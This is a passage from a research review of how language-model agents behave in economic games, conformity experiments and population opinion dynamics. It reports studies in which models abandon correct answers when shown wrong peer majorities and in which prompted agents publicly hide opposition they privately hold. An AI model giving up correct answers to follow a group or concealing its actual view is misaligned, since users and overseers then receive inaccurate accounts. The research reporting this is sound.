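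They estimated the weights and the flaws in decision-making together because the two can produce the same behavior. An agent that contributes little may not care about its partner, or it may care but fail to foresee that a low contribution will bring punishment next round. A method that assumed perfect planning would mistake the second kind of agent for a selfish one.

A simple public goods choice shows what the altruism number implies. Suppose a contributed token costs the agent 0.5 tokens on balance and gives the partner 0.7, and that equality, the environment and later rounds don't matter. (In the actual scenarios the cost was lower, from 0.025 to 0.475 tokens before any adjustment for unequal returns.) The value of contributing one token is then

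−0.5(1 − a) + 0.7a = 1.2a − 0.5

An agent that weights both payoffs equally has *a* = 0.5, so each token it gives is worth 0.1 to it, and it should give all ten. An agent with *a* = 0 loses 0.5 per token and should give nothing. Giving becomes worthwhile when *a* rises above 0.5/1.2, or about 0.42. Since every token has the same effect, an agent that chooses perfectly gives either all ten or none.

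When precision is limited, contributions change gradually as the weight passes the switching point of 0.42. At a precision of 20, the equal-weight agent would give 6.9 tokens on average and all ten only about a fifth of the time, while the selfish agent would give 0.6 on average. These two are still easy to tell apart, but agents with weights just above and just below 0.42 are not. To predict contributions, a researcher therefore needs to know how far an agent's weight is from the switching point and how consistently the agent acts on that weight.

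### Equal concern in the tests, almost none in the games

When the models had no instructions about what to value, the tests and the games gave very different estimates of their altruism and environmental concern. In the tests, all three models weighted their own and the recipient's payoff about equally, but in every game their estimated altruism was close to zero. Every model's estimated environmental weight was high in the tests and much lower in the games, and in the common-pool game it was close to zero for all three. Inequality mattered little in either setting.

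The difference has a large effect on the forecast in the public goods game. An agent with *a* = 0.5 should always contribute, because the two returns on a contributed token always add up to more than one. This assumes that both players' earnings convert at the same rate and that the environment doesn't count. Muse and Qwen instead made choices that earned a lot for themselves and little for the partner, and Gemma did the same to a lesser degree.

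In the other two games, a selfish agent can look cooperative. Suppose the threshold in the collective-risk game is ten tokens, the partner gives five, and missing the threshold carries a 90% chance of losing everything. An agent that keeps all its tokens ends the round with one on average. If it contributes five, it keeps the other five for certain and also protects the partner. If the risk is instead a 30% chance of losing half, keeping everything yields 8.5 tokens on average, so a selfish agent would contribute nothing. The partners earned more in this game and in the common-pool game, even though estimated altruism was near zero. A high contribution rate in one scenario is therefore weak evidence that an agent cares about others, and the rate may drop when the stakes change.

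Abels and colleagues then used the weights from the tests to forecast what the models would do in the last round of each game. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than the forecast implied.

In the last round there is nothing left to plan, so an agent that looks ahead values each option the same as one that considers only the current round, however much it would value later rounds. If the models gave equal weight to both players' outcomes but planned badly, their generosity should have reappeared in this round. It didn't, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation.

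Uncertainty about the partner can't be the reason either. By the last round, the partner's rule and the history of play determine what the partner will do, and the agent has been told the rule. It could work out exactly what each of its eleven options pays both players, except for the lottery in the collective-risk game. Formally, this is the same kind of decision as dividing tokens in a preference test.

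Other explanations remain. The tests list the payoffs, while in the games the model has to calculate them, though arithmetic mistakes would more likely make its choices erratic than consistently self-serving. In the last round, a model might repeat what it did earlier, when it still had future rounds to plan for. It might also respond to how its partner has behaved, which the utility function doesn't include. Abels and colleagues report setting the models to low reasoning effort for the tests but don't give the setting for the games, so a difference in reasoning could also contribute.

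### Do the tests invite generosity?

Another possibility is that a question about dividing money prompts a model to be fair. In the dictator game, one player alone decides how to divide a pot. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a theory that people share in this game because an equal split is the social norm and departing from it is uncomfortable. A model trained on human writing could reproduce the norm without any general concern for its partner's earnings.

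In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested how much such answers depend on how the game is described. In their version the recipient can refuse the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot, so the dictator has no selfish reason to give anything. Most of the ten models still offered close to half when told to play the dictator. The researchers then described the same payoffs as a currency trade. Someone back from Japan has yen that an exchange service will buy at full value, and asks the model what discount to offer an acquaintance who wants them. Any discount is a gift, like the dictator's offer in the original game.

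The table shows the share of the pot that each of five models gave away, as estimated by Cook and colleagues' regressions for prompts that didn't ask for a rationale.

| Model | Advising the dictator | Playing the dictator | Selling the yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 16% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 13% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 39% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

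The advising column is the fairer comparison for the yen trade, because the model recommends a number to someone else in both. That prompt also includes a reminder that the dictator wants as many points as possible, which should lower the offer. The two reasoning versions of Phi 4 still recommended about twice as much in the dictator game as in the trade. OLMo 2 also gave less in the trade, and only 17% there when it had to explain its answer. Plain Phi 4 barely changed. Gemma 3 gave nothing in the game or the trade, but gave about an eighth when the researchers recast the game as a landlord deciding how much to cut a tenant's rent. Whether the buyer was an acquaintance or a best friend made no clear difference.

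Some models' explanations suggest that they recognized the experiment. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. That would be a reason to offer 40% in the ultimatum game, where both players get nothing if the offer is refused, but it is irrelevant when the dictator keeps everything after a refusal.

So for some models, a division task seems to produce more generosity than the payoffs alone would. But the currency trade may bring in its own norm, that traders don't give discounts for nothing, so it isn't necessarily the true measure. The effect of the division task also explains only part of the gap that Abels and colleagues found, because their game prompts described choices as contributions to a community or effort on a community resource, which one would expect to encourage giving. The two studies also found different kinds of generosity.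 Cook and colleagues' models disliked unequal splits, while the weights from Abels and colleagues' tests describe agents that want the largest combined payoff and hardly care about inequality, so they would be almost indifferent to how a fixed pot is divided.

A cleaner test would present the same eleven pairs of payoffs once as a division and once as the last round of a game. If the choices still differed, the difference could only come from the description.

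### Instructed preferences carry over better

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, also detected no relation, on average, between a model's score on a preference test and how it played a game. They gave eight models the Slider Measure and then asked for their choices in the centipede game, where two players take turns over a growing pot. On each turn, a player can stop the game and take 75% of the pot, leaving the other player 25%, or pass, which lets the pot grow but risks the other player stopping next. A model that cares about others should tend to pass.

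Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and three failed most of a comprehension test about the game. The scores were also unstable. Listing the same nine splits in reverse order tended to lower them, and GPT-5.4's score moved from self-interested to prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own.

The result changed when Saponara and colleagues supplied the preference by putting a human participant's answers to the Slider Measure into the prompt and telling the model to act accordingly. Models given more generous answers were generally less likely to stop the game. The exception was the final turn of the version in which passing leaves both players with nothing, where it makes sense for a generous player to stop.

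Abels and colleagues saw something similar when they gave their models 24 personas, short descriptions of what to care about. The personas covered different mixtures of concern for oneself, others, equality and the environment. One persona cared about nothing, so it had no target. For the others, they compared the weights each persona was meant to have with the weights estimated from its choices. The correlation was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the preference tests.

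These correlations are high partly because many of the personas were extreme. The models distinguished personas that cared only about others from those that cared only about themselves, with average altruism estimates of 0.93 and 0.05 in the games. They were much worse at finer differences. Personas meant to put a third or a half of their weight on money had estimated weights of 0.47 and 0.48, respectively. A persona that cared only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game but only 0.42 in the common-pool game.

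Still, an agent with clear instructions showed broadly the same priorities in tests and games, so the tests can detect a preference that also guides play. The large gap appeared when the models had no instructions. An uninstructed model may have no firm priority between itself and a partner, so that its priority depends on the situation. This fits the results on solo tasks, where measured preferences predicted behavior well only when the test and the task were very similar. But the two studies share authors, and both use prompts to give the model its preferences, so they show more about how well models follow such instructions than about preferences that come from training.

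In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained preferences into GPT-4o. They fine-tuned one version on the choices a purely self-interested player would make in simple games, and a second, "moral" version on the choices of a player who also asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They then had the models set prices repeatedly in a market with two sellers. When the prompt emphasized competition, the self-interested version charged the equilibrium price, at which neither seller gains by changing its price alone, and the moral version charged less. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, both charged more than the equilibrium price. The trained preferences carried over to a new kind of interaction, but predicting the prices would also have required knowing the prompt.

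### One game predicts another

If preference tests predict choices in games poorly, a researcher could use a different game as the measurement. Abels and colleagues fitted their model to an agent's choices in one game and used it, unadjusted, to predict the same agent's choices in another. They compared these predictions with a forecast based on the agent's persona, which assumed the agent would follow the intended weights perfectly.

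The model fitted to the other game usually picked the agent's actual choice at least as often as the rival forecast did. It did better in every transfer to the collective-risk game and slightly worse in a few cases, such as transfers to the common-pool game for Qwen. It also always assigned a higher probability to what the agents did, but this was easy to do because the rival forecast assumed nearly error-free choices and so did very badly whenever an agent deviated. The collective-risk game was the best source for predicting the other two. Abels and colleagues suggest that this is because contributing in it has an immediate cost, as in the public goods game, and can prevent a shared loss, as in the common-pool game.

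Weights estimated in one game also generally matched the weights from another game better than the preference-test weights did. The difference was clearest for money and the environment, and was small for altruism in Gemma and Qwen.

Two things limit how much this result shows. The personas were in the prompt in both games, so some of what transferred was the instruction. The games also resembled each other more than they resembled the tests, because they used the same tokens, the same eleven options and similar wording. Ajzen and Fishbein's principle that attitudes predict behavior when the two closely correspond would lead us to expect the games to predict each other better, even if no deeper preference were involved.

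Forecasts that predicted choices well didn't always predict outcomes well. When Abels and colleagues used the common-pool game to predict the public goods game, their forecasts of each player's earnings and of what happened to the environment were worse than the rival forecast for all three models. Those forecasts also started each round from the real history of play. A forecast of a whole game would have to build on its own earlier predictions, so its errors could accumulate.

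### How far three models and a script can take us

Abels and colleagues wrote only one description of each game and each persona, so they can't say how much their estimates depend on the wording. Other work suggests the estimates could depend on it a lot. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that models played a game differently when it was translated, even though the rules and payoffs stayed the same. The models defected unconditionally most often in Arabic, while in English and Chinese they tended to repeat choices that had worked well and change those that hadn't.

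Three mid-sized models are also a narrow sample. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, so other models may not share the near-zero concern for a partner found in Gemma, Muse and Qwen. Models that cooperated often in the prisoner's dilemma also didn't demand less when bargaining. Abels and colleagues tested transfer only between games about contributing to or using something shared, not between those games and bargaining.

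The biggest difference between these games and a population is that the scripted partner follows a fixed rule, which the agent knows from the start. With an adaptive partner, the agent's choice also depends on what it expects the partner to do and how it reacts to what the partner has done. Weights on payoffs don't capture that reaction. Also, no game had more than two players or five rounds.

In Affonso's ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. Abels and colleagues' altruism number, *a*, predicts a different pattern when applied to a single round, leaving equality aside. Both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate should therefore cooperate if *a* is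 above 0.4. If it expects its partner to defect, it should cooperate if *a* is above 0.2, because cooperating then loses it 1 point and gives the partner 4 more. So any agent altruistic enough to cooperate with a cooperator should also cooperate with a defector. Some of Claude's defection may be punishment meant to restore cooperation in later rounds. Either way, predicting the model's next choice requires knowing what its opponent just did.

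## What happens to a preference when an agent sees what the others chose?

In a population, an agent may see what dozens of others chose before choosing, whereas in a two-player game it reacts to only one opponent. If it then shifts toward the choice of the majority it can see, it is conforming, and its own preference only partly determines its answer.

Most conformity tests use questions with a right answer because these make it easy to see when an agent has given up a judgement it would have made alone.

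### Giving up a right answer

This work follows Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people matched the lengths of lines after seven to nine of his helpers had all named the same wrong line. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that people went along with the wrong answer in about 32% of these trials, but in only about 5.5% when one helper gave the right answer.

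Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, put 11 models in a similar position. The models answered 3,299 multiple-choice questions from a collection of hard reasoning tasks, after six scripted agents had all given the same answer. In one version, the six were simply wrong. In another, they had been right in five earlier rounds and were wrong in the last one, so the model had some reason to trust them. In a third, they had been wrong before and were now right. For each version, the table gives the share of questions that a model answered correctly alone but then got wrong.

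| Model | Peers wrong | Peers right before, wrong now | Peers wrong before, right now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

Weng and colleagues call all three columns conformity rates, but in the last column the model moved away from a correct majority. Llama 3 70B gave up 15% of its correct answers when peers without a history contradicted those answers, and 70% when peers with a bad record agreed with them. An agent can therefore move toward a majority or away from it, depending on what it has seen that majority do before.

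The first column probably overstates conformity a little, because it counts any wrong answer, not just the one the six agents gave. Llama 3.1 405B lost 10% of its correct answers, but its overall accuracy changed by only 2.5 points, so it must have corrected a fair number of its wrong answers. Six agents who are all wrong are unlikely to have caused those corrections. Some of the changes in both directions may just be the model answering differently the second time.

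Smaller models were much easier to sway. Qwen2 7B gave up 95% of its correct answers when its peers were wrong, and corrected 99% of its wrong answers when its peers were right. It was therefore copying the group almost regardless of the question.

### The same answer alone, different answers in a group

In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) followed Asch's design more closely. They showed 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) an image and asked which of two lines, colored squares or boxes of dots matched a reference. They kept only images for which the model, asked alone, gave the right answer with a probability of essentially 1. They then showed the model up to ten wrong answers attributed to earlier participants and measured the probability that it would choose the wrong option.

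Every model became more likely to answer wrongly as the number of wrong replies increased, and in some the probability came close to 1. In people, the effect levels off once three or four others give the wrong answer. It also levelled off in a few of the larger models, but in most the probability rose steadily as the group grew. Conformity fell markedly when a fifth of the replies were right and almost disappeared when half were.

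Bellina and colleagues varied how similar the two colors in an image were and found that Qwen2.5 32B conformed more on harder images, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The model had answered correctly on all of these images when alone, so a researcher with only the solo results couldn't tell which answers it would change after seeing the others' answers.

They also tested whether a more confident model resists the group better and found no consistent relation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they measured confidence by the model's raw score for the right option, whereas a choice depends on the gap between the two options' scores. They had also kept only images on which the model was already certain, so how strongly it favored the right answer varied little.

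Soffer and colleagues found much lower rates of conformity. They gave 12 open-weight models nine sets of questions, from line lengths written out as text to science questions and logic puzzles, along with seven replies that all named the same wrong answer. They counted a model as conforming only if it switched to that answer. The models conformed 13.3% of the time when they had to answer immediately and 6.7% when they reasoned first. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, reached 40.8%, while no other exceeded 16.9%.

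There is no single rate of conformity for a model or for models in general. Bellina and colleagues used two options and up to ten peers, while Soffer and colleagues used mostly text questions with more options. The findings on dissent also differ. Several correct replies helped a great deal in the image tasks, but in Soffer and colleagues' experiment one correct reply from the majority's own group made no difference. Weng and colleagues found that a single dissenter raised Qwen2 72B's conformity rate from about 30% to about 40% in one of the versions with a history.

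Who the peers are also affects how often a model conforms. Soffer and colleagues told each model that it belonged to Group Blue and labelled the other participants Blue or Green. The labels were arbitrary, but the models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.4% of the time and one from the other group 4.2% of the time. When the peers were labelled "AI assistant" or "human participant", the rates were 17.4% and 11.8%. Bellina and colleagues, however, found that calling the peers "chatbots" lowered conformity and calling them "scientists" or "judges" raised it. The two studies may differ on AI peers because Soffer and colleagues told the model that it was an AI assistant too, which put it in the same group as those peers.

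Following others can be reasonable. If seven people who usually answer correctly all disagree with you, you are probably wrong. But seven copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent people.

### A curve that combines preference and majority

A question of preference has no right answer, so an agent has only its own leaning and the others' choices to go on. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) removed the leaning too by using meaningless options. They showed each agent everyone else's current choice and asked it to choose again. In groups of 50 copies of a single model, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For nine of the ten models compared at this group size, a curve that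 physicists use for magnets described well how an agent's choice depends on the majority. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes moved slightly against a small majority.

In the 2026 experiments with Gemma described at the start, De Marzo and colleagues reintroduced individual preferences. They studied nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, mostly political, with a few harmless ones such as cats and dogs. For each model and pair, they estimated the response function, here the probability that an agent chooses A given how the other agents' choices are split between A and B.

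They describe the state of the population by A's lead, *m*, which is the number of agents on A minus the number on B, divided by the total. With 35 agents on A and 15 on B, *m* is 0.4. It is 0 at an even split, 1 if everyone is on A and −1 if everyone is on B. The response function is then

P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin, so P runs from 0 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the majority pulls the agent. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at a large β it nearly always joins the larger side. The number *h* is the bias toward A, in the same units as the lead. An agent with *h* = 0.2 is equally likely to choose either option when B leads by 0.2, or 60 to 40. With *h* = 0.5, B has to lead 75 to 25 for the options to be equally likely.

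Taking the logarithm of the odds, as for Bradley–Terry scores, gives

log-odds of A = 2βh + 2βm

The second term is the social influence that a Bradley–Terry scale leaves out. It is zero at an even split, leaving only an ordinary preference gap.

### When a population can stay on the side its members disfavor

Suppose the agents favor A, so *h* is positive, but most of them currently hold B. At each step one randomly chosen agent looks at the others and chooses again. If the chance that it picks A is larger than the share of agents now on A, then A gains ground on average. If the chance is smaller, A loses ground. The population comes to rest where the two are equal. The share on A is (1 + m)/2, so setting it equal to P(m) gives

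m = tanh(β(m + h))

A majority for B can persist only if this equation has a solution with *m* below zero. Plotted against *m*, the left-hand side is a straight line with slope 1 and the right-hand side is a curve. At an even split, the curve lies above the line because the agents favor A. The curve's steepest slope is β. If β is 1 or less, the curve never climbs faster than the line, so the two meet only once, on A's side, and the population drifts to a majority for A from any starting point.

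If β is greater than 1, the curve can be steep enough to dip below the line on B's side and cross it twice more. One crossing is a stable point with a large majority for B. The other, nearer to the even split, is a tipping point. A population with a larger B majority than at the tipping point moves toward the stable point, and one with a smaller B majority moves back to A.

A stronger bias lifts the curve and brings these two crossings together. They merge when the curve just touches the line, which means that its slope there is exactly 1. The slope at a resting point is β(1 − m²), so the curve touches at m = −√(1 − 1/β). Putting this value back into the equation gives the largest bias at which a majority for B can still hold:

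h_max = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh(√(1 − 1/β))

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so h_max is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. h_max is 0.14 for β = 1.5 and 0.43 for β = 3, so a majority can override stronger preferences when agents influence one another more.

### Two models that look alike at an even split

One hypothetical model has β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, and another has β = 0.8 and *h* = 0.5. Because β*h* is 0.4 for both, they each choose A 69% of the time when the others are evenly split.

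| | β = 2, h = 0.2 | β = 0.8, h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A when the others are evenly split | 69% | 69% |
| Chooses A when 90% of the others are on B | 8% | 38% |
| Where a population that starts 90% on B settles | 94% on B | 88% on A |
| Where a population that starts evenly split settles | 99% on A | 88% on A |

When 10% of the first population is on A, an agent that chooses again picks A only 8% of the time, so A's share falls until it levels off at 6%. In the second population, an agent choosing at the same 10% share picks A 38% of the time. This raises A's share, which makes the next agent more likely to pick A, and the population returns to A. The first model has a tipping point where about 71% of agents are on B, while the second has no tipping point.

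A single measurement at an even split can't distinguish these two models, because it determines only the product βh. The same 69% could come from a weak bias with a strong pull from the majority or from a strong bias with a weak pull. Both models have a preference gap of about 139 Elo points, but seeing that all the others chose B shifts the first model by 695 points and the second by 278.

An even split still gives the agent social information, because the list of peers shows it that opinion is divided. In Bellina and colleagues' image tasks, models shown an evenly split list answered almost as they did alone, but those questions had right answers. On matters of opinion, a model could take a divided group as a sign that both views are acceptable, or that it should stay neutral. The *h* in De Marzo and colleagues' fits is therefore a bias within a group and may differ from what a solo test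 would find.

The 94% figure comes from an equation that describes a very large population. In a small one, a run of chance choices can carry the agents past the tipping point. A rough calculation from the same formula suggests that 50 copies of the first model would stay on B for several dozen updates per agent on average before returning to A, 100 copies for several hundred, and 200 copies for tens of thousands. Whether a small group keeps a disfavored majority therefore depends partly on how long one observes it.

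The starting split matters even more. If 50 copies of the first model each answered alone and chose A 69% of the time, about 34 or 35 would start on A. The population would drift toward B only if fewer than 15 started on A, which would practically never happen. Interaction would instead turn the 69% preference into near unanimity on A, and the solo measurement would have predicted the winning side correctly. For B to win, something else would have to put a large majority on B first, such as an instruction, a different model that worked on the task earlier, or a few early answers that later agents copied one after another.

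### What the nine models did

De Marzo and colleagues plotted every combination of model and opinion pair by β and *h* and checked which met the condition for a lasting disfavored majority. The condition held for more than 60% of pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. The smaller models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had a lower β and fewer such pairs.

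These percentages give the share of pairs on which a population could stay on the disfavored side after getting there, not the share on which it would get there. On the gender pair described earlier, somewhere between 35 and 40 of the 50 agents had to start on the disfavored side before any of Gemma's populations ended there. On "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels", Gemma's population recovered from every start because its bias is stronger than the pull of the majority. Llama 3.1 8B recovered on the gender pair because its agents follow the majority less.

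To test the theory, the researchers drew 20 random pairs for each model and ran ten simulations per pair, with 95% of agents starting on the disfavored side. The formula's boundary separated the pairs whose populations stayed on that side from those whose populations returned to the favored one. The formula therefore correctly predicted where whole populations end up from how single agents respond to a given split. The bias alone would have predicted the same winner from every start. A group of agents that never change their opinion can also push a population to the other side, and on pairs where both sides are stable, the population can stay there after those agents leave.

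The biases of different models are mostly positively correlated across the 100 pairs, especially within a family, so you can often guess which side a model leans to from another model's answers. The pull of the majority varies more between models. Within three families the larger model tended to have a higher β, but the difference was pronounced only for Qwen 2.5.

This seems to contradict Weng and colleagues, who found that larger models were more independent. The two results are compatible if the effect of size depends on the type of question. A larger model is more likely to know the answer to a reasoning problem, which gives it a reason to disagree with the group. It has no such advantage on a question of opinion, and it may be better at noticing what the list of peers shows.

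The bias can also change with group size. When De Marzo and colleagues varied the population from 20 to 500 agents for three models, *h* tended to shrink as the population grew, while β stayed level or rose slightly. Larger groups were therefore at least as likely to get stuck. In the 2024 study, by contrast, β fell with group size in most models. That study estimated that Llama 3 70B could coordinate in groups of up to about 30 and GPT-4o in groups of up to about 80. The two studies used different models and different kinds of options, and it is unclear which difference explains the change in β's behavior. A measurement at one group size may therefore not hold at another.

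### Does the setup produce the result?

The prompt in these simulations gave each agent a list of names and opinions, but no arguments, task or consequences. One could reasonably object that an agent will use the list because it has nothing else to use.

De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings of the introductory sentence, presenting the list as fellow assistants' views, a survey, a group discussion and so on. The curve stayed S-shaped with every wording, for three models and three opinion pairs. But β and *h* changed somewhat, enough to move some pairs across the boundary, so whether a disfavored majority could hold on a particular pair depended partly on that sentence. Every version kept the same list and closing instruction, so the test doesn't show what agents would do with more information.

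*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) ran 100 scenarios in which 20 agents discussed a policy, such as a full-time return to the office. The prompts gave 16 agents private reasons to oppose the policy and four agents reasons to support it. Before the discussion, YS asked each agent for its honest view to confirm that it held the assigned one. The agents then spoke in turn, and each could see the whole conversation so far. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of the opponents said nothing against the policy in public.

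The prompts had told opponents that they seemed to be in the minority and that they wanted to fit in. When YS removed both statements, the rate was still between 52% and 92%. So agents with arguments of their own can also hide a preference that most of the group shares. When someone then openly objected and asked whether others felt the same, opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of GPT-4o's scenarios, but in no more than 26% of any other model's scenarios.

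This doesn't quite show the same mechanism. YS scored statements by keywords and counted neutral ones as conforming, so some of the agents may have just been tactful. Each policy was also endorsed by an employer, a university or some other group, and agents may have been deferring to the endorser. The first speaker had no majority to follow. The preferences were also instructions in a prompt rather than leanings from training.

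An agent without memory also responds the same way to the same list whether it is currently on A or B. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, reminded each agent of its previous answer and told it what percentage of its peers had answered the opposite. The response was again S-shaped, but the threshold for switching depended on the model. Gemini 1.5 Flash usually switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini could switch when only a minority did. The threshold also differed between switching from yes to no and from no to yes.

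When agents have memory, those on A and those on B respond differently to the same majority, so one curve can't describe both. The starting point is still no less important. If agents change only when more than 70% of the others disagree, few agents in a population split 60 to 40 would have reason to change, so the population could stay near that split, whichever option started ahead.

Reasoning might weaken conformity more than memory does. De Marzo and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum in the models that offer it. In Soffer and colleagues' study, conformity rates fell by half when the models reasoned, and most group labels stopped having an effect. But those questions had answers that a model could work out. A model can't check the majority that way when it chooses between cats and dogs, or between globalism and nationalism, so reasoning may not reduce conformity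 in those cases.

In an interview with Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo described the limits of the earlier experiment: "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". He expects that adding goals or rewards would make coordination easier. That seems likely if agents are rewarded for agreeing, which would effectively raise β. A reward for choosing well would instead raise *h* for the better option and make it harder for a majority for the worse option to last. Predicting the behavior of a working system would require measuring β and *h* again with its actual prompts and incentives.

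### What "misaligned" means here

De Marzo and colleagues call it collective misalignment when interaction leads a group away from the option it would settle on from an even start. Their definition compares a population only with other populations of the same model, whereas "misaligned" in AI safety usually describes a system that acts against what people intend or value.

By this definition, a population of agents is misaligned if it settles on pasta when it would otherwise have settled on pizza. A population that starts with a majority for "science-based policy" and stays there is also misaligned if the model leans toward "faith-based policy". People don't agree on which answer an aligned model should give for many of the pairs, such as capitalism and socialism, and the researchers didn't test whether the models' leanings matched anyone's values.

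They nevertheless conclude that agents which are "perfectly aligned when tested alone" can collectively adopt the opposite position. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that a majority can keep a population in a position its agents would otherwise leave. This would be a safety problem if the agents leaned the way their developers wanted, but a safeguard if training had left the model with a bad leaning and the starting majority was better.

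## Which of several equally good outcomes does a population settle on?

In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, agents only name the opinion they support and gain nothing by agreeing. In many other tasks, agents benefit from agreeing. For example, two programs that exchange files need a common format, though it may hardly matter which one they use. A task like this has several equilibria, which are patterns of choices where no agent would gain by changing only its own choice. Economists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the process that determines which equilibrium a population reaches. This process can lead to an outcome that no agent prefers.

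### Everyone prefers stag and everyone hunts hare

The standard example is the stag hunt. Two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. A hunter who chooses stag gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise, while a hunter who chooses hare always gets 3. If both choose the same animal, neither gains by switching alone, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium.

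A hunter who thinks her partner will choose stag with probability *p* earns 4*p* on average from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is worth choosing only if *p* is above 75%. Suppose many agents meet at random, and one agent at a time switches to the choice with the higher average payoff against the current population. If half of them hunt stag, stag averages 2 and hare 3, so the next agent picks hare. That lowers stag's average payoff for the agent after it, and eventually everyone hunts hare. If 80% hunt stag at the start, stag averages 3.2, and the same process ends with everyone hunting stag.

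If a researcher asked these agents which outcome they prefer, they would all truthfully say stag, and from an even start her forecast would be wrong. A utility scale would help her more than a ranking, as long as it included the outcome of hunting stag alone, because the threshold depends on the distances between outcomes:

threshold = (hare − stag alone) / (stag together − stag alone) = (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 75%

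If hare were worth 1 instead of 3, the agents would rank the outcomes in the same order, but the threshold would be 25% and an evenly split population would move to stag. Even an exact measure of how much the agents value each outcome gives a forecaster only the threshold. The forecaster also has to know how many agents start with each choice, or what they expect one another to do.

### Payoff, risk and mistakes

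John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named two ways to compare equilibria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets a higher payoff in it, as stag does here. Risk dominance depends on how much each player loses by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. A hunter who abandons a partner on the stag hunt loses 1, since she gets 3 instead of 4. A hunter who leaves the hare equilibrium loses 3. Multiplying the two players' losses gives 1 for stag and 9 for hare, and the equilibrium with the larger product, hare, is risk-dominant. When both players face the same two options and payoffs, the risk-dominant option is the one with the higher average payoff against a partner who chooses by tossing a coin.

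Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when it conflicts with risk dominance. Five years later, Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* modeled imperfectly rational agents, who respond to what others have recently done and occasionally choose at random. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as random choices become vanishingly rare. In games like the stag hunt, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one.

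This happens because one equilibrium takes more mistakes to leave than the other. Suppose 20 agents all hunt hare and each makes a mistake in 1% of rounds. At least 15 of them would have to hunt stag by mistake in the same round before stag became worth choosing. If all 20 hunt stag, five mistakes in the same round are enough to make hare the better choice. That is about 10^20 times more likely than 15 mistakes, but it would still happen only about once in 700,000 rounds. A population that started on stag would stay there through any ordinary experiment, so stochastic stability may be of little use for predicting the outcome of a run of a few hundred rounds.

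### Two players with different favourites

Coordination is harder when players want to agree but prefer different options. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested this with the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players earn nothing unless they choose the same option. If both choose football, one player earns 10 and the other earns 7, and if both choose ballet, the payoffs are reversed.

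People often solve this game by taking turns, so the researchers paired GPT-4 with a scripted partner that alternated between the options. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, so its preference predicted all of its choices. It matched its partner half the time and earned an average of 5 points per round, whereas taking turns would have earned it 8.5.

To test whether GPT-4 had noticed the pattern, Akata and colleagues asked it to predict its partner's next move. It predicted correctly from the fifth round on, and from the third when it was only watching the game, but it didn't use these predictions to choose its own moves. When they prompted it to predict the partner's move before making its own, it began to alternate in the fifth round. They then had 195 people play the game with GPT-4, and the people also matched its choices more often when it was prompted to predict first. The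 payoffs were the same throughout, so measuring GPT-4's preferences couldn't have predicted these differences in behavior.

Akata and colleagues also compared game families by dividing a model's score by the most it could have earned. GPT-4 reached 99% in games where one outcome is best for both players and 80% in the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes. The gap exaggerates the problem, because the maximum assumes that the model gets its favourite outcome in every round, so even perfect turn-taking in the game above would score only 85%.

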